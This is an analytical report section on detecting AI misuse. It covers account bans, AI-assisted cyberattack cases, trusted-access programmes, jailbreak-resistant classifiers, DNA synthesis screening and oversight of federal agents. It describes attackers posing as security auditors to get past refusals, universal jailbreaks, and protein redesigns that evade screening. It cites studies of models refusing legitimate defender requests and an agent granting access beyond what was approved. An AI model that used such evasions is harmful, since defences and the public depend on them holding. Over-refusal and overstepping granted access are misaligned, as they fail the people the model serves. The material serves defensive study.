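In the worked example, the developer scans a million sessions for every harmful one. This scanning is a kind of surveillance even if no person reads most of the sessions, because an automatic judgement can still lead to someone losing their account or being reported to the police. People may avoid asking about an illness or a protest if they think a machine is assessing them. A system built to find people making weapons could also be retrained to find dissidents.

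Developers address privacy concerns mainly by limiting who can read users' conversations. Anthropic says that, by default, its staff can't read conversations retained under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Many business customers still objected because of their confidentiality duties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Under this system, Anthropic's software looks for misuse, but alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

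This works well against a stolen password or a rogue employee. It is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the alert would go to the culprit. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, and those it consulted include large banks, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI is testing a different compromise called Private Safety Processing. The company's existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The new system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The narrow signal protects privacy, but it could leave a reviewer with too little evidence to tell a genuine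 alert from a false one.

Restricting access only partly addresses the risk that a developer or a government might change what the system looks for. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow, which makes a change easier to notice. But the list describes what Anthropic intends, and only an independent inspection could confirm that the classifiers follow it. Monitoring can also protect privacy. Anthropic's September report describes customers who used Claude to build systems for identifying and tracking dissidents, and the dissidents had no other way to stop that work.

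Wrongful suspension is the more immediate risk for most users. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer whose Google account was suspended in November 2026 while he was trying to use Antigravity, Google's programming agent. Other developers began to worry that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI tools. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake, for reasons unrelated to AI use. It also said that when someone misuses one of its AI services, it disables only that service, after a warning. This limit is sensible because some mistakes are inevitable, and it reduces the harm they do.

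Published figures don't show how often developers suspend the wrong people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Many of these bans may be unrelated to dangerous requests, since Anthropic also bans accounts created in countries it doesn't serve. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, cites Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones for the second half of 2025.

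About 3.3% of those appeals succeeded, but that isn't the share of bans that were wrong. Fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed. Some of the rest presumably belonged to spammers who opened new accounts, and others to innocent people who gave up. Anthropic may also have wrongly rejected some appeals. It could estimate the share of wrongful bans much better by having a separate team re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

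## Detecting misuse for cyberattacks

A security tester working for a hospital and a criminal who wants to extort money from it may send a model the same request to examine a server and find a way in. Only the tester has the hospital's permission, and nothing in the request proves it. Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning that they can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on who makes them and why.

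Most of the useful evidence is therefore outside the request. OpenAI limits its programme for security professionals to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test. A developer can sometimes find out who owns a server from its address, but permission to test it is usually in a private contract. The user's activity over time is often more revealing. A tester normally keeps to an agreed list of systems and finishes with a report, while an extortionist moves from one unrelated organisation to the next and copies data in bulk.

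Users' own explanations are weak evidence of their intent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Google's Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and presented its search for flaws as research. Even a record of honest work can be misleading. According to Anthropic, one criminal claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

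*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks. The results cast doubt on whether an attacker's sophistication, or range of techniques, still indicates how dangerous the attacker is.

### The documented cases

Most public evidence of AI-assisted attacks comes from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a hacker who used Claude Code to steal data and extort victims. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a suspected Chinese state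 group that used Claude Code agents to carry out most of its campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same method.

All but the last of these cases come from Anthropic. The last is Google's.

| Case | First sign | Known duration | Targets | Company's response | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, August 2025 | Not stated | Victims hit within about a month | At least 17 organisations | Banned the accounts, built a new classifier | Little, as the victims are unnamed |
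| State-linked espionage, November 2025 | Suspicious activity on Claude in mid-September | Anthropic took ten days to map it | About 30, a few of them breached | Banned the accounts, informed victims and authorities | Little beyond Anthropic's account |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | More than 20, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Disrupted it, shared intelligence | Microsoft described one of the methods in July 2026 |
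| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group, 2026 | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | About 200 customers of one software supplier, and many others | Banned the accounts, worked with authorities and victims | Published network addresses |
| Espionage group in China that included two students, 2026 | Not stated | At least a month | About 50 | Banned the accounts, added monitoring | Little |
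| Lone activist against European parties and media, spring 2026 | Not stated | A month | 42, at least 14 of them breached | Disrupted it, shared intelligence | Published addresses and domains |
| Criminals planning a mass break-in, May 2026 | Google found the attack program | Possibly stopped before use | Unknown | Worked with the software's maker | The maker can confirm the flaw, but not AI's role |

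The second column is the most disappointing, because without the first sign, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a classifier, an analyst or a victim's complaint uncovered the operation. Anthropic gives this information for some of the influence operations it has reported. One investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries. Saying "a classifier" or "a tip" in the cyber cases would hardly help an attacker. The reports also omit the time between an account's first harmful request and its suspension, which would be the best single measure of how well the monitoring worked.

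Outside confirmation has improved somewhat. Security researchers criticised the November 2025 report because it contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses or file codes that defenders can look for in their logs. The research organisation MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue of attacks, but its entry takes even the group's code name from Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence. Several of the 2026 cases include indicators. Microsoft's report on the theft of data from hotel guests is stronger support, because Microsoft wrote about the operation two months before Anthropic did.

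In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a case that is better corroborated than most, because evidence from the victims' inboxes and from OpenAI's own records pointed to the same people. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, were already tracking. In at least one instance, someone had registered an account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. The accounts' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

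Google's May 2026 case is unusual because it started with code rather than a suspicious user. Google Threat Intelligence Group was examining criminals' attack programs and found one that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The program had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google concluded from these features, with high confidence, that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, in which case monitoring Gemini would not have detected the misuse.

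Checking an account owner's identity doesn't help when someone else is using the owner's stolen access keys, and banning the account punishes a victim. The activist in the table paid for no AI. He searched public software packages for keys that companies had left in them, then mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. The developer has to notice that an account normally used to answer customers' questions is now being used to scan political parties' websites, though the owner may notice an unexplained bill first.

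### Blocking, verifying and holding back

The simplest response is to block whole classes of requests. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic by default blocks both prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Security professionals can apply to have the dual-use blocks relaxed, but they can't unlock prohibited uses through a self-service application.

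Blocking also stops many legitimate requests from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. A model trained with an emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5% among requests with equivalent meanings, even when the user stated that the work was authorised.

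Ignoring a claim of authorisation is reasonable, since attackers make the same claim. Refusing a request because of its vocabulary is harder to justify, because an attacker can rephrase a request more easily than a defender can guess which word caused the refusal. The study only included requests from defenders, so it can't show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

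Trusted access programmes verify users before giving them capabilities withheld from the public, rather than relying on claims users cannot prove. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer classifiers from general models for approved defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants must pass identity checks, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised.

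OpenAI measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a working exploit:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. A verified defender whose work includes attacking systems to test them therefore gains little from the lower tier. These are the most dangerous requests OpenAI could choose, so the figures don't show how often ordinary defenders are blocked in routine work. The benefits for defense can be large. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system's core that could give an intruder wider privileges, and it is helping the maintainers fix them.

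Verifying users' identities doesn't show what they will do next, and it makes their accounts worth stealing. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. According to Anthropic, other groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026, which makes a stolen password much less useful. It also recommends that approved users specify which systems an agent may access and have a second model review risky actions. Records of these limits and reviews would help an investigator if a tester went beyond the contract.

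The most cautious option is to delay a model or release it in stages. Anthropic delayed its Mythos model in April 2026 over fears of misuse, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. By October, Anthropic had brought a later version, Mythos 5.1, into a three-tier verification programme.

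OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In its tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, before any classifier acted, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but at first gave its advanced security abilities only to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would initially obstruct legitimate work more than it wanted, including some work unrelated to security.

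Each approach makes up for a weakness in another. Blocks work immediately and on everyone, but they can't account for whether a user has permission. Verification adds that check, though it is slow and covers only users who apply. Delaying release protects against attacks that the classifiers aren't ready for, but it also keeps a useful tool from defenders, so it makes most sense when the developer gives them early access.

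### Attacks on the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography used online. The flaws don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

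Attacks on public encryption standards are unusually hard to monitor, because checking who owns the target doesn't help tell research from misuse. A hospital owns its server, but no one owns a public encryption standard and anyone may try to break it, so researchers have no contract that would distinguish them from spies. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both note.

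A monitor would instead have to judge the mathematics. A request to repeat a known attack is fairly easy to recognise, but a new attack may look like ordinary number theory until the last step, and there is no earlier example to train a classifier on. The joint statement doesn't specify what the new safeguards block or how academic cryptographers could get an exemption. Extending the safeguards to internal models is sensible, because the unreleased models made the discoveries, and checks on customers' traffic wouldn't cover an employee using one.

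### What the victim can see

The hospital from the opening example can see logins, file transfers and programs running on its own machines, but not the attacker's prompts. Its first clue may be how fast this activity happens. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

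Speed combined with adaptation is a stronger sign of AI than speed alone, because backup programs and simple scripts are fast too. A script that hits an error usually stops or repeats itself, but an agent tries something different a few seconds later, and may do so on several machines at once. An attacker can slow an agent down to avoid notice, but this loses some of the agent's advantage and gives defenders more time.

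With only three hours, an alert also can't wait until morning. The hospital can let its software suspend a suspicious login automatically, as long as doctors have another way to reach patients' records. Matching files against known malware is becoming less dependable. The Russian group in the table, for example, used agents to rebuild its programs whenever a security product recognised them. Defenders do better looking for actions the thief can't avoid, such as exporting an entire mailbox.

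Decoy credentials cost almost nothing and produce very few false alarms. A decoy is a password or access key that opens nothing, left where an intruder would search. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so a single attempt justifies an investigation, and the low base rate of attacks matters much less than it does for a developer scanning millions of sessions. Decoys should suit AI-run theft particularly well. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates tested every credential they found before using or selling it, and an agent that does the same will set off the decoy. Attackers may learn to recognise decoys, however, and a careless employee or a security scanner will occasionally trigger one.

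Once the hospital finds an intrusion, it may want an AI company's help to trace the source. It first has to guess which company to ask, as Hugging Face did after the OpenAI agent's attack (which was not misuse by a person). It should then ask the company to preserve its records immediately, since logs kept for only 30 days may soon be deleted. A useful request includes exact times, network addresses, any email addresses the attacker used, and distinctive text from the attacker's programs or messages.

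Small details such as the email address in OpenAI's 2025 case matter because a company that stores no prompts may still keep customers' registration details, and it can find a match in them without reading a conversation.

In return, the hospital needs to know what the attacker took, which hospital accounts the attacker still controls, and whether the same user targeted anyone else. The AI company can answer most of this without naming its customer, and can leave the police to obtain the name through a court order. It should also check whether the account's owner is another victim, because the requests may have come through a stolen key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers now buy anonymous access through intermediaries that create and rotate accounts automatically. In those cases, the company may be able to trace the requests only to a reseller.

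### Whether open models make provider monitoring pointless

Sceptics argue that this monitoring achieves little because attackers will move to openly released models that nobody monitors. They have good evidence. The criminals Google described apparently used some model other than Gemini, and anyone can download the agent frameworks used in several of the 2026 attacks. Anthropic concedes that none of its cases depended on a wholly new technique. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

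But attackers' behaviour suggests that hosted models were still valuable to them in 2026. They stole keys, paid brokers and created false accounts to get access, and one group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased model. Few would do this if a free, downloadable model worked as well. Anthropic's cases don't show how many attackers have already switched to downloadable models, because the company sees only those who use Claude. Google has slightly broader evidence because it also investigates break-ins for victims, and it too found attackers seeking anonymous access to premium models.

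The sceptics are therefore right that blocking gives defenders time to fix flaws only until an open model catches up, which is a strong reason to give defenders the best models early. But they are wrong about monitoring for now, because it keeps some value even after open models catch up. Attackers who stay with a hosted model for convenience still leave evidence that investigators can use to identify them and warn their victims.

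Refusing a request that an open model will answer mainly hinders defenders who follow the rules. Developers could retest each blocked class of request against the best open models every few months. If those models give the same help, developers could answer the requests but still log them.

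## Detecting misuse in biology

A graduate student working on a vaccine and someone hoping to start an epidemic could both ask a model why one strain of a virus spreads more easily than another. In cybersecurity, an investigator can find the target and ask its owner whether the test was authorised. A question about a virus has no target, so there is no owner to ask, and most of the preparation for a biological attack would look like ordinary research.

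Developers also learn less from later events in biology than in cybersecurity. A hospital often discovers a theft of its data within weeks. Someone with dangerous biological advice would still need materials and probably months of laboratory work, so any harm would come long after the conversation, and doctors might at first mistake it for a natural outbreak. There are very few confirmed cases of people misusing AI models this way, but a single successful attack could kill thousands of people or more.

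### Setting a threshold with almost no examples

One way to set a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering it if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For small *p*, this is roughly *p* > *C* ÷ *H*. If helping a fraudster does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an innocent user, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. If *H* is the harm from an epidemic, it could be a billion times *C*, and the developer would have to block nearly every question about biology.

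That conclusion is wrong because it attributes the full harm of the epidemic to a single answer. Most answers add little to what is already in textbooks, and refusing to give them slows down people who develop vaccines. *H* should be the harm multiplied by how much the answer raises its probability, which is very hard to estimate. Anthropic started cautiously, blocking nearly all biology questions when Fable 5 launched.

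Unlike in cybersecurity, developers also can't tune biology monitors on past cases. If a monitor had caught all three known real cases, its true recall could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because a monitor with that recall would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. To show that recall was above 95%, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 real cases, and nobody should hope to collect that many. Developers instead measure recall on prompts that experts or models have written. A long period without detected misuse doesn't help much either, since it could mean that the safeguards work, that nobody has tried, or that an attempt is still under way.

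### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections defined in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy requires the stricter level whenever the company can't show that a model is far enough below it.

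The previous level included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds controls against theft of the model and requires safeguards that are, in Anthropic's words, "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability". These safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a trick that works only once is much less useful.

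OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, and then the reasoning version of GPT-5, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. *GPT-5*, the model's safety report, defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both companies adopted these rules voluntarily.

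Safeguards that began as a precaution are now routine. OpenAI applies its High safeguards to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The two-stage checks on GPT-6 Astra also cover biology. Anthropic backs up its live classifiers with more powerful ones that run afterwards and look for jailbreaks the first set missed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the policy has pushed the company to build stronger safeguards but has been less successful at measuring the danger. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but developers release more powerful models before the trials finish.

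### What the classifier studies measured

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from those. The method suits biology because it needs no real cases of misuse, but it can't supply examples of a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

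In the first study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for public use. Anthropic then built a milder version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. In a public demonstration that February, 339 people tried to get the system to answer questions about chemical weapons. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

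Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor, which combines the probes and the two-stage design that Anthropic now uses on ordinary traffic.

| | First classifiers, milder version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | About 95% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks | All but one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts by human attackers |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | About 0.05% of real traffic |
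| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

Cost and refusals both fell substantially, and those changes are easy to interpret. The two figures in the first row can't be compared directly, because machine-written prompts and paid attackers test different things, and the 198,000 attempts include many variations on the same failed idea. Neither figure measures recall against a patient person with real biological knowledge.

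The refusal rate can also mislead, because its denominator is all traffic. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were refused. To learn how much its classifiers hinder researchers, a developer should publish the rate for biologists separately.

Some models do less well in outside tests. The non-profit SecureBio tested OpenAI's model on a mix of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The test was run before release and counted refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the other high-risk prompts would have raised an alert in OpenAI's monitoring.

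### Trusted access for biologists

Strict classifiers most hinder researchers who study dangerous organisms, so Anthropic exempts some users from them. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan to give advanced biological capabilities to institutions with a suitable mission, expertise, governance and safeguards. OpenAI has also built a model for life scientists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the model is better at biology than the general model it is based on, and the company rates it "High", which is below the top level, "Critical".

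Approving institutions for access makes more sense in biology than in cybersecurity. A university with a laboratory usually has safety staff who know which organisms each group may handle, so an AI company could ask what project was approved and compare an account's requests with it. The approved project would partly replace the missing contract. But small laboratories and those in poorer countries may have no such staff, and could lose access for reasons unrelated to risk.

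Approved users still need monitoring. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Such a scientist would pass any check on identity or employer. AI developers that lift a block for approved accounts should therefore keep logging what those accounts do.

### Design tools that nobody watches

Biological design tools are specialised models that propose proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. Researchers often download them and run them on their own computers, so the developer has no conversations to scan or accounts to suspend. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) reports a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of 1,196 biological models. The share was 1.4% among those that aren't language models.

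Many of these tools may have no plausible harmful use, so the percentages may overstate the risk from missing safeguards. But only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones need safeguards. About one in five was adapted from an earlier model, and a model adapted from one without safeguards also starts without them.

Google DeepMind has tried to make the output of such tools recognisable with SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes it in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The watermark is a proof of concept, and someone running an open tool could leave it out. It would probably help more to reassure DNA suppliers about honest customers than to catch dishonest ones.

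### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer can't cause harm until somebody makes it. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so those companies may notice misuse that an AI developer missed or never saw. A careful supplier compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern" from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

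Screening traditionally looks for resemblance to known sequences, but AI design tools can produce a protein that works like a known one without closely resembling it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran the more than 70,000 resulting variants through four screening programs. Thousands got through. The researchers then worked with the programs' makers on a fix, which three of the four adopted. Afterwards the programs flagged, on average, 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

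The study was entirely computational, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. The 97% figure is for redesigned versions of proteins already on a list, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expects the danger of proteins with no known relative to be much harder to predict. The fix may not last. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents' abilities may have left many current screening methods inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security.

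The law varies widely between countries:

| Place | Position in December 2026 | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal funding, phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| European Union | Proposed by the Commission; no EU-wide duty in force | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers are considering a law | Nobody, though the guidance addresses all suppliers and users |

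The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a NIST-verified program. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, must block any job that a verified program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

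Earlier American rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so independent verification is the biggest improvement. The biggest gap is that a supplier with only privately funded customers can ignore the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes two scientists who raise other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use.

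If a buyer splits a sequence across several orders, an investigator can use records to piece it together later. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* makes this argument, and its signatories also expect traceable orders to deter some buyers.

Screening practice in Europe is uneven. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and an EU-wide law. The Commission chose a law and included it in its Biotech Act proposal, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In June 2026, ministers agreed on the package's directive, which is only one step towards making it law (Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026)). One option in Britain is to amend existing laws to require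 customer checks and reports of suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

National rules have limited effect when DNA can be mailed across borders. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

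The DNA supplier and the AI developer each see a different part of the same project, and they keep their records for very different periods. Three years after planning for an attack began, investigators could find out who had ordered a sequence, but a developer that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted the ordinary conversations behind the order. Developers could narrow this gap by keeping flagged biology conversations for years, with strict limits on who may read them. Someone also has to combine the supplier's and developer's information while there is still time to act. Monrad and colleagues want to build ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement, which they see as an increasingly important complement to refusals and access controls.

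### How much models help a novice

Two trials published in February 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence about whether this monitoring is urgent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

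*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer-based work. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

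The results are compatible because models can supply knowledge and planning more easily than manual laboratory skill. The laboratory trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further through them. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

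People who doubt that models help much conclude that laboratory skill is still the main barrier. They would block fewer biology requests and put more effort into physical checkpoints and preparation. Gronvall, for example, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, whatever the source of the next pandemic. More worried people reply that both trials are out of date, since the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and that proof could come only after an attack. OpenAI takes this view in a statement quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*.

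The worried side has the better case for keeping the safeguards, because a wrong refusal does little harm compared with an epidemic and the trials can't rule out serious help. But the doubters' argument is useful for deciding what to monitor. If practical skill is the obstacle, a novice gains little from one forbidden fact and much more from weeks of advice on why an experiment keeps failing. That advice leaves a long record in one account, so developers could reasonably answer more single questions if they reviewed long biology projects by unverified users more closely.

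## Limiting and supervising agents in federal systems

A misuse monitor would not have caught the helpdesk agent's error in letting Maria Ortiz edit claimants' bank details, because nobody misused the agent. The agency could have prevented the error by limiting what the agent could do and checking its riskier actions more carefully. US federal agencies are required to do some of this, but how much depends on how they classify the agent.

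The main policy is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), dated 3 April 2025. It covers AI that agencies build, buy or use, except AI used as part of a national security system. Its strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" uses and exempt intelligence agencies. M-25-21 leaves in place the requirement that every federal information system have a security approval called an authorization to operate.

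### Which agents count as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as people's rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, information the government marks as sensitive, or access to housing, jobs or government services. OMB also lists uses that it presumes are high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

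Under M-25-21, an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a manager's approval of each request doesn't keep the agency's helpdesk agent in Ortiz's case from being high-impact. Ortiz's manager, Daniel Reid, approved only read access, and the agent chose the group, so the agent's output was the real basis for the change.

It is less clear whether the memo covers this kind of effect. The memo's presumed high-impact uses include controlling access to IT systems for benefits, but that seems to refer to claimants logging in, not staff. The agency would be wise to treat any agent that can grant rights over claimants' money or data as high-impact. An agent that only reports ticket status could stay outside the category.

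### What the agency must do

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The last column applies them to the helpdesk agent.

| Practice | Requirement | For the helpdesk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Run old tickets through it, including some where a group's rights have since changed |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality, effects on rights and privacy, costs, an independent internal review, and a signature accepting the risk | Name the person who accepts the risk of wrong access |
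| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Compare the rights granted with the rights requested |
| Training | Periodic training for the people who operate the AI | Teach staff what each directory group allows |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Stop and ask a person when a group's rights are unclear |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected, when appropriate | Let staff contest a refusal |
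| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let staff report access they shouldn't have |

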